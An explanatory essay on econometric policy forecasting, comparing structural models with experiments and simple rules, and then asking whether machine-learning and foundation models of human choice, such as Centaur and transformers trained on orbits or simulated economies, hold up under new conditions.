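Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, argue that estimating only part of a model's structure works for policies whose effects fall within the variation in the data used for estimation. For example, an economist can estimate how wages affect working hours from past wage changes, without modeling people's underlying preferences. But if a government introduces an income tax for the first time, with several brackets and sudden jumps in the amount owed, a worker may gain by cutting their hours just enough to stay below a threshold. The average response to past wage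 changes doesn't show how many workers would do so, and Galiani and Pantano think forecasting the tax's effects might require a complete model of how people choose between income and free time.

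## Do structural models forecast untried policies better than experiments and simple rules?

A government planning its first income tax may need a complete model of how people choose, because nothing it has observed resembles the tax. The model's forecasts could still be inaccurate, and economists seldom compared structural forecasts with what happened after the policy changed. Many lost faith in structural models without such comparisons, partly because of a study of job training that involved no forecast.

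### A lottery and two surveys

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work demonstration in the United States gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training in small groups, then tried to place them with employers. The trainees included women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. A lottery decided which of about 6,600 people in the evaluation got places, so the losers' later earnings show what the winners would have earned without the programme.

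In 1986 Robert LaLonde used this lottery to test the methods economists rely on when there is no lottery. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes how he kept the people who had received training but replaced the lottery's losers with people from two national surveys. In 1975, before the training, men in the trial earned about $3,000 on average, while men in the two surveys earned about $14,000 and $19,000. LaLonde then applied the usual corrections, such as regressions that control for age, schooling and race, or that compare how much each group's earnings grew.

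The lottery showed that the programme raised yearly earnings by $886 for men and $851 for women. With the survey groups as controls, the regressions often implied large losses, and the estimates varied widely from one equation to the next. Heckman's more structural method, which models the decision to join the programme alongside earnings, came somewhat closer to the experimental results, but LaLonde still found a "considerable range of imprecise estimates".

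Tests of fit did little to identify the equations that agreed with the trial. LaLonde's more revealing check was to estimate the "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. A sound method should give an estimate near zero, but many of his equations gave large negative estimates.

Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that economists should run this kind of check first and discard the methods that fail it. Heckman wrote that the surviving models closely matched the trial, but Todd and Wolpin, who build structural models themselves, wrote in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2020) that a wide range of estimates survived the check.

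Ten years later Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the trial's estimate using *propensity scores*, each person's probability of having taken part in the programme given their recorded characteristics. They used the scores to discard survey respondents who didn't resemble any participant. They worked only with men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the trial had found a gain of $1,794. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later showed that Dehejia and Wahba's success depended heavily on which men they had kept.

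In a review updated in 2025, Imbens and Xu tried modern methods on these men, including several that use machine learning. With one survey, every method that adjusted for the men's characteristics produced a gain, and several came close to $1,794. With the other survey, after they removed people without close counterparts, the trial's own figure was $306 and every method produced a loss, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the trial's figure. With both surveys, every method estimated a large negative effect on 1975 earnings. The methods give similar answers once the groups are comparable, but they all assume that people with the same recorded history would have earned the same without the training. In these data that assumption seems to be false.

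The assumption can be reasonable with better records. Imbens and Xu reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that had six years of earnings from before the win, and the same kind of check found no problem. The methods Heckman, Hidehiko Ichimura and Todd used reproduced the results of another training trial only when the comparison group came from the same surveys or records and the same local labour market as the participants, and when the data described in detail what led people to join.

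### The case for better designs

The movement that followed got its name, the *credibility revolution*, from Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. In 2010 they argued that improvement in applied work had come "mostly from better research designs" (quoted in Rust 2014, *The Limits of Inference with Theory*). A good design uses people whose treatment differs for reasons they didn't choose, such as a lottery, a cut-off date or a law that changes in one place but not another. An economist with such a design doesn't need a theory of why people join a programme. Microeconomists usually call this the reduced-form approach, in contrast to the structural one.

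Angrist and Pischke also complained that economists who study particular industries forecast the effects of untried policies without checking that such forecasts are accurate. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work* (Pathak and Shi, 2017) quotes their remark that supporters of this work "seem to favor it as a matter of principle".

Heckman, who prefers to start from an explicit model, conceded much of the evidence against the early structural work. Estimates of how taxes and wages affect working hours were sometimes absurd, and some estimates of how much trade unions raise wages were implausibly large. Small changes in the assumed equations or the assumed distribution of unobserved factors could change the results greatly.

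### Whom does an experiment describe?

Suppose a town has 2,000 unemployed residents. It offers 1,000 of them, chosen at random, a free place on a training course, and 600 accept. Of the other 1,000 residents, 200 pay for the same course themselves. A year later, those offered a place earn €12,800 on average and the others earn €12,000.

The offer raised average earnings by €800 and the share of people who trained by 40 percentage points. If an offer can affect earnings only by getting someone to train, and nobody stays away because of it, the whole gain comes from those 40 in every 100. Each of them gained, on average,

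€800 / 0.40 = €2,000

This is the *local average treatment effect*, or LATE, which Imbens and Angrist introduced in 1994. It is the average effect on *compliers*, the people who train if they get an offer and don't train otherwise. It doesn't measure the effect on the 20 in 100 who would have trained anyway or the 40 in 100 who turn down a free place.

The difference matters if the town then makes the course compulsory. Suppose the course would be worth only €500 to the people who turned it down. An official who applied the €2,000 to everyone whom the new rule brings in, 80 in every 100 residents, would forecast an average gain of €1,600 per resident. The true gain would be

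0.40 × €2,000 + 0.40 × €500 = €1,000

The lottery can't measure the €500, because those people never took the course. But if the town is only deciding whether to repeat the offer next year, the €2,000 is the right number, in line with Marschak's maxim that a decision rarely needs every parameter.

A different way of getting people to train would produce a different LATE. For example, a cash bonus for finishing the course might attract people who need money quickly but gain little from the training. The economist Marc Bellemare points out that researchers using different valid sources of variation can get different estimates, and usually can't tell which is closest to the average effect.

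### What the critics said and how Imbens answered

In 2009 Angus Deaton, and separately Heckman and Sergio Urzúa, objected that economists were relying too much on experiments and their substitutes. One complaint was that researchers let the method determine the question, so that they found a lottery or a cut-off date, estimated the effect on the people who responded to it, and only afterwards asked whether the estimate was useful. Heckman later wrote that researchers in this literature often define a policy's effect as whatever their estimator converges to.

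Most trials also test only one version of a programme, because trials are expensive. Todd and Wolpin note that the results are typically uninformative about the costs and benefits of other versions. The town's lottery, for example, doesn't show what a shorter course or a smaller subsidy would do.

Michael Keane disputed that experiments need fewer assumptions. He argued that all empirical work in economics relies heavily on assumptions, and that structural modellers state theirs more openly. For example, the LATE calculation for the town assumed that nobody stays away because of an offer, which is a claim about behaviour. In 2002 Edward Vytlacil proved that the standard assumptions behind the LATE are equivalent to a general model of choice in which people take a treatment when its expected benefit to them exceeds its cost. Trial results also depend on who agrees to take part, and people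 who dislike risk may refuse to have their treatment decided by lottery.

Imbens replied the same year with *Better LATE Than Nothing* (Imbens, 2009), which defended establishing effects firmly for a clearly described group of people. The title implies that the LATE may not be the number one would ideally want. According to the Financial Access Initiative, he also argued that evidence from several methods is more useful than evidence from one, and that randomised experiments deserve a special place among types of evidence. Deaton rejected that special place. But Innovations for Poverty Action (2009), a research organisation, suspected that he would welcome more trials and objected only to the claim that other evidence doesn't count.

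The disagreement is largely about which error is worse. If the town uses the €2,000 to plan a compulsory course, it has a reliable answer to a slightly different question, whereas a structural model would address the town's own question but perhaps get the answer wrong. Todd and Wolpin admit that structural estimates almost always rest on extra assumptions about the form of the equations and the distribution of errors, "usually chosen for computational convenience". They add that researchers may not even agree on how to model basic behaviour, such as whether a household decides as one person or its members bargain. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone how much these assumptions distort the results, so the useful evidence comes from forecasts that were later checked against actual outcomes.

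### Trains, pensions and salespeople

The best-known forecast concerned BART, the rail system that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1970s. Before the trains ran, Daniel McFadden and his colleagues recorded how a sample of people travelled. They fitted the multinomial logit model, also called the Boltzmann rule, with values that depended on factors such as travel time and cost. They then added the train as a new option with its own times and fares, and later compared the predictions with how the same people actually travelled. Officials had forecast that BART would carry 15 per cent of commuting trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual share was 6.2 per cent.

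McFadden wrote that, given the standard errors of the forecasts, "we were lucky to be so accurate". The Boltzmann rule handles similar options badly, as with the two pastas, and a train is more like a bus than it is like a car. McFadden later said that his team's methods for dealing with this were inferior to current ones.

Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise (1992) studied a large American company that offered some older workers a bonus if they retired during a limited period. They fitted three models to retirements from before the offer and used them to predict who would leave. In two, workers weighed the value of retiring now against the value of waiting. The third was a purely statistical equation relating retirement to variables such as pay and pension. The two behavioural models forecast the response much better, but the more elaborate one did no better than the simpler one.

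Rust's favourite practical success is a study of contact lens salespeople by Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair (2011). The company paid them a salary plus commission on sales between a quota and a ceiling. The estimated model showed that the best salespeople slacked off once they reached the ceiling. Misra and Nair recommended a lower quota and no ceiling, and the company adopted the plan. The salespeople changed their behaviour as the model had predicted, and revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about $12 million a year.

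A correct forecast doesn't always change a policy. Rust and Sungjin Cho estimated a model of a car rental company and concluded that it would earn more if it kept its cars longer and discounted the older ones. The company ran a controlled experiment, and profits rose by more than the model predicted. But the company didn't change its policy, possibly because a conglomerate bought it soon afterwards and the managers were afraid to explain the idea to their new owners.

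### Using a trial to test a model

Todd and Wolpin argue that trials and structural models work better together than apart, and describe two ways of combining them. A researcher can fit the model to one arm of the trial and check whether it predicts the other. Or the researcher can fit the model to both arms, so that the treatment provides variation that ordinary data lack. Some studies do both, in that order.

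In 2006, Todd and Wolpin studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school. The government had assigned villages to the programme at random. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of schooling and fertility to families in the villages without grants, then predicted how the grants would affect families in the other villages.

It may seem impossible to learn how families respond to a grant from families who never received one. But children in the villages could earn wages, and those wages varied. Suppose a family has 1,000 pesos a month from the parents' work, and a child could earn 300. If a grant pays 100 for attending school, the family will have 1,100 pesos if the child studies and 1,300 if the child works. Now take a family without a grant whose parents earn 1,100 and whose child could earn 200. It also has 1,100 if the child studies and 1,300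 if the child works. If the families are otherwise alike, the attendance of children in the second village predicts how the grant will affect children in the first. (The pesos are invented, and the actual model follows families over many years.)

This approach assumes that families treat a peso of grant money like any other peso. PROGRESA paid the grants to mothers, so the assumption could fail if mothers and fathers spend money differently. Rust nevertheless called the forecasts for the hidden families reasonably accurate. Todd and Wolpin could then compare grant schedules that Mexico had not tried, which the trial could not do. They found one that would produce more schooling at a similar cost.

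Angrist and Pischke might credit the trial rather than the model. They quoted the economist Paul Gertler, who said that thirty countries had adopted similar programmes because of PROGRESA.

Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan (2012) also held out one arm of a trial, this one in rural India, but they fitted their model to the treatment group. An organisation that ran village schools gave some teachers tamper-proof cameras to prove their attendance. It paid them 500 rupees a month for attending up to ten days and 50 rupees for each further day. Absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with the other schools, and children's test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

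That result alone doesn't show whether the cameras or the money raised attendance. The pay rule helps to separate the two effects. A teacher with a camera who has attended five days and has four working days left can't get past ten, so coming in earns nothing extra. A colleague who also has a camera but has already attended ten days earns 50 rupees by coming in. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan used such differences to fit a model of whether teachers with cameras came in each day, and found that the teachers responded strongly to the money. They tested the model against teachers in the schools without cameras and against a later change in the pay rule, then used it to work out the cheapest way to achieve a given level of attendance.

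Estimating a structural model takes more data than who received the treatment and what happened to them. In PROGRESA, it depended on the government's extensive surveys of families in both groups of villages. Nobody could have estimated how families weigh a child's wages from a trial that recorded only school attendance.

### Boston publishes its forecasts first

A researcher who holds out half of a trial can still try several models and report the one that matches the hidden data. Even one who never looks at that data may have heard how the programme turned out. Pathak and Shi avoided these problems in Boston by publishing their forecasts before families made their choices, and they reported what happened in a revised version of their study (2018).

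Until 2013 Boston had three school zones, each with 25 to 30 elementary schools, and parents ranked schools in their zone or within a mile of home. The mayor wanted children to attend schools closer to home and asked Pathak and Shi to forecast the effects of several plans. The city chose a plan that gave each family its own list of schools, based on the family's address and the schools' test scores. For a typical applicant to K1, the first of two kindergarten grades, the plan added three schools, removed sixteen and kept nine.

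Conditions were unusually good for structural modelling. Pathak and Shi had families' complete rankings and the walking distance from each home to each school. The city's assignment algorithm also gave parents no reason to misstate their preferences, because ranking a popular school first couldn't hurt their chances at their second choice.

Their choice model was again the multinomial logit. The value of a school depended on its general popularity, its distance, whether the child had a sibling there, its test scores and a few other characteristics. For comparison they used a simple rule that needs no estimation and assumes that families rank the child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then (for children learning English) a suitable language programme. Among the remaining schools, families prefer those in a higher quality tier and, within a tier, the nearest. City staff and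 consultants had been reasoning in a similar way.

Pathak and Shi forecast three outcomes for each of 14 neighbourhoods: the chance that a child who wanted a place at a high-tier school would get one, the distance to the assigned school, and the number of children without a place. The table gives the overall error across neighbourhoods, so lower is better. K2 is the second kindergarten grade.

| | K1, simple rule | K1, choice model | K2, simple rule | K2, choice model |
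|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast published in advance** | | | | |
| Access to high-tier schools (percentage points) | 26 | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Distance (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Children without a place | 30 | 22 | 34 | 41 |
| **Same models, with the actual applicants** | | | | |
| Access to high-tier schools (percentage points) | 22 | 5 | 22 | 12 |
| Distance (miles) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
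| Children without a place | 8 | 7 | 15 | 14 |

In the published forecasts, the choice model was clearly better for K1. For K2, the rule was slightly better on two of the three outcomes. Pathak and Shi had tested both methods on the previous year's data and expected the choice model to do better in both grades.

Most of the error came from predicting who would apply. The choice model can't do that, so Pathak and Shi projected the number and type of applicants from the previous four years. They expected 1,482 children to continue from K1 to K2, and 2,051 did. They expected 2,196 new K2 applicants and got 1,875. They also expected 31 per cent of K2 applicants to be eligible for English-learner programmes, but only 15 per cent were, after another office in the school department changed the test.

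When Pathak and Shi reran both methods with the families who actually applied, the choice model was more accurate on every outcome. Its advantage was large for access and tiny for children without a place. The rule's error for K2 access rose from 13 to 22 with the correct applicants. It had done well earlier because its mistakes about what families wanted happened to offset the mistakes about how many would apply. For example, it had predicted that more than half of families would put a top-tier school first, but fewer than 35 per cent did.

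Pathak and Shi then tested whether the reform had changed families' preferences by refitting the choice model to the rankings families submitted under the new plan. The refitted model predicted outcomes no better than the one fitted to the old rankings. Its error for access was 7 points for K1 and 13 for K2, compared with 5 and 12 for the old model. They concluded that the model had captured stable parts of families' preferences.

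Some individual parameters changed considerably. In the model fitted to the last year of the old system, having a sibling at a school multiplied the school's weight in the Boltzmann formula by about 8. A year later the figure was nearly 14. The estimated pull of language programmes on children learning English fell by about half. Pathak and Shi find that many of the changes are statistically significant but hardly affected the outcomes the city cared about. These forecasts therefore didn't require strictly invariant parameters.

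Boston wanted to compare plans, so an error matters most if it changes which plan looks better. Nobody can observe how the rejected plans would have worked. Pathak and Shi used as their yardstick the choice model refitted to the new rankings and run with the actual applicants. They then counted how often other forecasts reversed the order of two plans:

| Forecast | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|
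| Choice model fitted to old rankings, actual applicants | 5% |
| Choice model fitted to old rankings, projected applicants | 16% |
| Simple rule, projected applicants | 32% |

Guessing would reverse half of them. The city could well have chosen a different plan if it had known who would apply, but the choice model gave much better guidance than the rule. This comparison somewhat favours the choice model, because the benchmark is another version of that model.

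An experiment could not easily have replaced the forecast. Families' school options had barely changed between 1988 and 2013, so the city had little past variation for estimating the effect of changing them. A trial of one new plan wouldn't have shown how the others compared. The reform gave Pathak and Shi useful variation, but only after the city had made its decision.

### How far to trust the record

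In these studies, models of people's choices usually forecast better than the alternatives they were compared with. They beat a statistical equation in the pension study and the official forecast for BART, and in Boston they beat the simple rule once the list of applicants was right. That last advantage is less certain for a real decision, since nobody has the right list in advance. A trial remains the more trustworthy way to measure what a programme did, as LaLonde's comparison shows, but predicting the effects of a version nobody has tried requires some model.

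Few tests of structural forecasts exist, and they probably make the models look more accurate than they are. Pathak and Shi knew of no other study since BART that had published a choice model's forecasts before a reform and then checked them. In most of the other tests, the people who built the model also chose how to judge it, and researchers have less reason to write up a model that fails. Some failures have been published, though. For example, Craig Peters (2006) found that standard structural simulations did not accurately predict ticket prices after airline mergers.

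Rust, himself a structural modeller, concluded in 2014 that there were still "relatively few clearcut successes" in which such models had measurably improved policy. He doubted that those on the other side of the debate could list many more. When he asked Charles Manski, an economist sceptical of strong assumptions, for the best example of success in econometric policy making, Manski replied that he could not easily think of any empirical social science that met so high a standard.

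The successful forecasts also concerned fairly modest changes. Commuters got one more way to travel, salespeople and teachers got a different pay formula, and Boston's parents got a different list of familiar kinds of schools. Rust's example of a harder case is American welfare policy. In a 1983 study by Robert Moffitt, only 69 per cent of eligible families took part in the main welfare programme for poor families, and modellers explain such figures by adding a cost of stigma to people's preferences. But a government can increase the stigma by publicly disparaging claimants, and Rust thinks that American administrations did so while they were changing the rules. A model fitted before such a campaign can't reliably predict how much the stigma will grow. Wolpin, who has simulated time limits on welfare, agreed that those forecasts aren't credible to anyone who believes the new policy would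 carry a different stigma from the old one.

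## Do the most accurate models of human choice hold up in new situations?

The model that forecast Boston's school choices started from a theory of how parents rank schools, but many of the most accurate models of human choice now contain little or no theory. Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning can outperform classic economic models at predicting bargaining, risky choices, and people's future jobs and wages. Researchers may test these models on held-out choices of the same kind as the training data, or on a task that nobody in the training data faced. Success on the same kind of choices implies little about success on a new task.

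### Ten thousand gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Participants chose between two gambles, such as a sure $5 and a 40 per cent chance of $15. The experiment included 9,831 such pairs, compared with fewer than 300 in the largest earlier data set. The researchers trained neural networks on about 9,000 pairs and tested them on the rest.

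The networks differed in how much theory the researchers built into them. The most restricted one followed expected utility theory:

P(A) ∝ exp(η Σ u(xᵢ) pᵢ)

Gamble A pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and η has the same role as β in the Boltzmann rule. The network could learn only u, the function that turns money into value. A second network could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice. The least restricted network took all the payoffs and probabilities from both gambles as input and could combine them in any way.

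| Model | Pairs where it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned value function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with learned functions | 82.3% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |

The unrestricted network, which uses no theory, gained only 3.4 points over expected utility and needed far more data. The mixture in the last row combines two value functions and two ways of distorting probabilities according to the gambles on offer. It matched the unrestricted network with less data. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*) later studied more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games and again found that a network predicted better than the leading theories.

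The gambling study's out-of-sample test used new gambles from the same collection, shown to online participants in the same format. Laboratory participants behave differently. A network tuned to an earlier set of laboratory choices has a squared error about five times as large on the online choices. The online participants split more evenly between two gambles even when one was clearly better, as you would expect if some were guessing. Adding guesses and noise to the laboratory network accounts for more than half of the difference. So the network with the best score had probably learned, in part, how carefully people answer online surveys, which is of little use for predicting how they would choose a pension.

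### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They built a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which include more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical p of e^(−0.44), or 64 per cent. The table gives the main scores as these percentages, so higher is better.

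| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of options (three instead of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The kind of task (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none |

The first row shows the usual test, in which the researchers held back data from a tenth of the participants in each experiment. The other rows show harder tests, because Centaur had not trained on those experiments. Centaur also predicted behaviour well in six further experiments, including some on moral decisions and economic games.

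Some of these wins are less impressive than they look. In the third row, Binz and colleagues took the rival's parameters from a similar task with two options, and its 38 per cent is barely better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three. Centaur could also use a person's earlier choices to adjust to that person, while each rival used the same parameters for everyone. In the last row, 19 per cent is about what random guessing would score, since the questions come from a law school test that usually gives five options.

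Other researchers object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition and argues that the same method would fit almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not people produced them. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur predicted human players' responses with 64 per cent accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35 per cent. This shows the trained model is specific to people, but the objection is to the method, which would presumably have fitted the artificial agent too if they had trained the model on its choices.

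The dispute has continued over the two-step task, in which a first choice leads, with some uncertainty, to a second choice that may bring a reward. Some people repeat whatever was just rewarded, while others plan using what they know about where each first choice leads. Centaur's simulated participants show the same mixture, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) denies that models of this kind are general across domains.

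A missing mechanism matters if conditions change in ways that the 160 experiments don't cover, but not for predicting how a planned experiment will probably turn out, which is one of the uses Binz and colleagues suggest. They say that their participants come mostly from rich Western countries and that the data focus on learning and decision-making. None of their tests covers people whose taxes, prices or software have just been changed.

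### Moving a model to new people and new lotteries

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, measured how much predictive accuracy a model loses when a researcher fits it to one group's data and applies it to another's. They used data on certainty equivalents. If you would be equally happy with $3 or a coin flip for $10, your certainty equivalent for that coin flip is $3. The data covered 44 groups of participants from 14 papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group.

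They compared expected utility theory and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from the answers to similar lotteries. When they trained and tested the models on the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility theory.

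Then they fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. They divided its error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group, so a score of 1 means that the transferred model predicted as well as the best model fitted to that group. In the earlier version of the study, by Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), the middle 90 per cent of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods can transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest sometimes does much worse.

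Andrews and colleagues tested whether the random forest fails because it is so flexible that it learns each group's quirks. They used a study of 30 countries in which almost all the groups had valued the same 28 lotteries. If flexibility were the main problem, the random forest should have done badly there too, but its errors were indistinguishable from those of the theories. When they instead trained the models on one lottery and predicted another, the theories did much better than the random forest.

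Their simplest example shows why. Suppose that the only training data are an answer of $3 for an even chance of $10 or nothing. An expected utility model in which z dollars are worth z^0.58 fits that answer, and so does a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery. Now ask both about a 10 per cent chance of $20 and a 90 per cent chance of $10. If people value this at $11, the utility model's prediction of $10.90 is nearly right, while the tree still predicts $3 for a lottery that can't pay less than $10. (The researchers give a curvature equivalent to z^0.36, which doesn't reproduce the $3, but their point is unaffected.)

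The random forest's worst failures came after training on a narrow range of lotteries. In three groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes, and only the probabilities varied. After training on one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's. In the other 1,763 transfers, it averaged about 1.4 times prospect theory's. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap between the two models.

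This is good evidence that theory helps when the inputs change, as when an insurer introduces a plan with unfamiliar payouts. But a policy change can also alter how people respond to the same inputs, which was Lucas's concern. The 30-country test is the closest these data come to that case, and the theories had no clear advantage there. The earlier version of the study also warns that data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to be interchangeable in the way its method assumes. Estimating how well forecasts transfer across policy changes would take many pairs of before-and-after datasets, and few exist.

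### Predicting orbits without gravity

Nobody knows the mechanism behind human choices, so it is hard to check whether Centaur contains it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used planets instead, because physicists know the law that governs their motion. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

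Kepler could predict orbits very accurately too, by treating them as ellipses. Newton's law of gravity also gives the force on a planet, so it can answer questions that Kepler's ellipses can't. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further to predict forces, which should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law. Its predictions were poor. They then used software to find the formula that best matched the predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

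m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. In one sample of solar systems, the software found cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all wrong. When a comparison model received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities as inputs, the same software recovered Newton's law every time.

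A similar test on the board game Othello suggests how a model can predict well without learning the mechanism. The researchers trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, and about 90 per cent of the networks' top predictions were legal. They then trained one network further to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards usually allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Boards that allow the same moves are almost interchangeable for predicting a legal move, so the original training did little to make the network distinguish them. Similarly, readings from a flat road give a modeller no reason to separate the engine's force from the air's resistance.

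Other researchers had found that they could recover the Othello board from a transformer's internal activity with a simple statistical test. Vafa and colleagues accept that the information may be there, but argue that the test can't show whether the network uses it when it learns something new. Their own networks were small by current standards, and they trained each one from scratch on a single kind of data. The results show that near-perfect prediction is possible without the mechanism, but not that larger models with broader training lack it.

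### Simulated economies under new rules

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) applied a similar test to policy. Xu simulated economies from known equations and trained several predictors, from a linear equation to transformers, on data from a single policy rule. Each had to predict the next period's economy from the current one and the new shocks. While the rule stayed the same, typical errors were between 0.004 and 0.08 times each variable's normal variation. Xu then changed the rule. The table gives the transformer's errors under the new rules.

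| New rule | Trained under the old rule only | Trained under many rules |
|---|---|---|
| Larger and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two central banks also respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The new spending rule moved the economy into conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, and the transformer's errors there were very large. A linear equation did better, with an error of 0.69. The predictors lost much less accuracy under the other two rules, which kept the economy near conditions in the training data. In three other economies, the new rule raised unemployment benefits, taxed carbon or made it cheaper to start a firm. Each change moved the economy into new conditions, and Xu found errors between 3.3 and 18.9.

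For the last column, Xu trained the transformer on the same amount of data, but from many rules and with larger shocks. This cut the error under the new spending rule by about 90%. However, the test rules lay within the range of the training rules, so the transformer did not have to handle an entirely unfamiliar policy. Xu acknowledges this and leaves testing on a withheld rule for later work. Such data are also hard to obtain. Xu could generate them because the true equations were known, but a real central bank would have to use a model that may be wrong, and a transformer trained on its output would inherit any mistakes.

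### Does broad training produce structure?

Defenders of large models can reply that narrow training caused these failures. A network trained only on orbits can do well with shortcuts, but shortcuts should become less useful as the range of tasks grows, until learning the mechanism is the easiest way to do well. Some evidence fits this. Binz and colleagues also trained a smaller Centaur, built on a language model with 8 billion parameters, on exactly the same psychology data as the larger one. It predicted behaviour well in familiar experiments but less reliably in new ones.

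Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which makes good decisions under enough changes in conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Their proof shows how to work out that model from the agent's decisions.

Suppose an agent bets every day on whether a room is warm or cold, and wins €1 if it is right. When the heater is on, the room is warm on 80 per cent of days. An experimenter turns the heater on with probability q and otherwise opens the windows, which always makes the room cold. The agent knows q but can't observe the room. A bet on "warm" wins with probability 0.8q, so the best policy is to switch from "cold" to "warm" when 0.8q passes one half, at q = 0.625. Someone who sees the agent switch there can calculate how often the heater warms the room, 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, without examining the agent's workings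 or the room.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, the calculation gives an approximate answer. An agent that never averages more than 5 cents a day less than the best policy could switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the estimated effect would lie between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt repeat this reasoning for every variable that affects the reward, and show that the error shrinks as the agent gets closer to the best policy.

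The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent has to do well under every mixture of interventions on the individual variables, and it has to know which intervention is in force. No single policy can be best under all of them, since otherwise the agent could do well without adapting. The result also excludes the exceptional cases where causal effects cancel exactly. Most importantly for interventions on people, the agent's decision may affect its reward but not the conditions on which the reward depends. Betting on the room's temperature or taking an umbrella meets this condition, but a phone assistant that reorders a list does not, because the new order changes what its user chooses.

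A follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), removes this last restriction by considering agents that act on their environment over many steps. It proves that any agent that reliably achieves long sequences of goals must have learned to predict what its actions do. An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have learned this. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its environment, so it doesn't cover an assistant that can't observe everything its user wants.

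Both theorems assume an agent that already does well under the changes in question, so neither implies that training on a wide range of data will produce one. Centaur has passed a few tests under new conditions, but the first theorem requires success under every mixture of interventions.

### Searching for relations that stay the same

Another approach looks for stable relations directly, by comparing data from different environments. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2016, relies on the principle that an outcome should depend on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, as long as nobody intervenes on the outcome itself. The method tries every set of predictors, keeps those whose relation to the outcome doesn't change detectably between environments, and reports only the predictors that appear in every set it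 kept.

Suppose that a café's soup sales Y depend on how cold the day is, X, and that the number of dirty bowls Z depends on sales:

Y = X + U

Z = Y + V

All the variables are in standardised units, and U and V are independent noise. In the first year X and U have variance 1, and V has variance 0.25 because the staff count the bowls carefully. The best prediction of sales from both variables is 0.2X + 0.8Z, which has an average squared error of 0.2, compared with 1 for the weather alone. Anyone who selects predictors by fit will therefore rely on the bowl count.

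In the second year the weather varies more, so the variance of X is 4, and the staff are careless in counting, so the variance of V is also 4. The old equation with both variables now has an error of 2.6, while the weather equation's error is still 1.

Invariant causal prediction would detect the difference by comparing the two years. It rejects using X and Z together because their best weights have changed from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2. It rejects Z alone because Z's slope has changed from 0.89 to 0.56. It also rejects using no predictors because sales vary more in the second year. The only model it does not reject is the one that uses X alone.

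If the method's assumptions hold, it will rarely report a predictor that isn't a direct cause, but it will often report nothing. For example, if the weather had varied equally in both years, sales would have had the same distribution both times. The empty set would then have survived as well, so no predictor would have appeared in every surviving set. The guarantee from Peters and his co-authors also assumes that the data include all the relevant common causes. If the environments differ because people have changed their expectations, the equation for the outcome itself has changed. The method may then find no stable set, even if the data include every variable an economist could measure.

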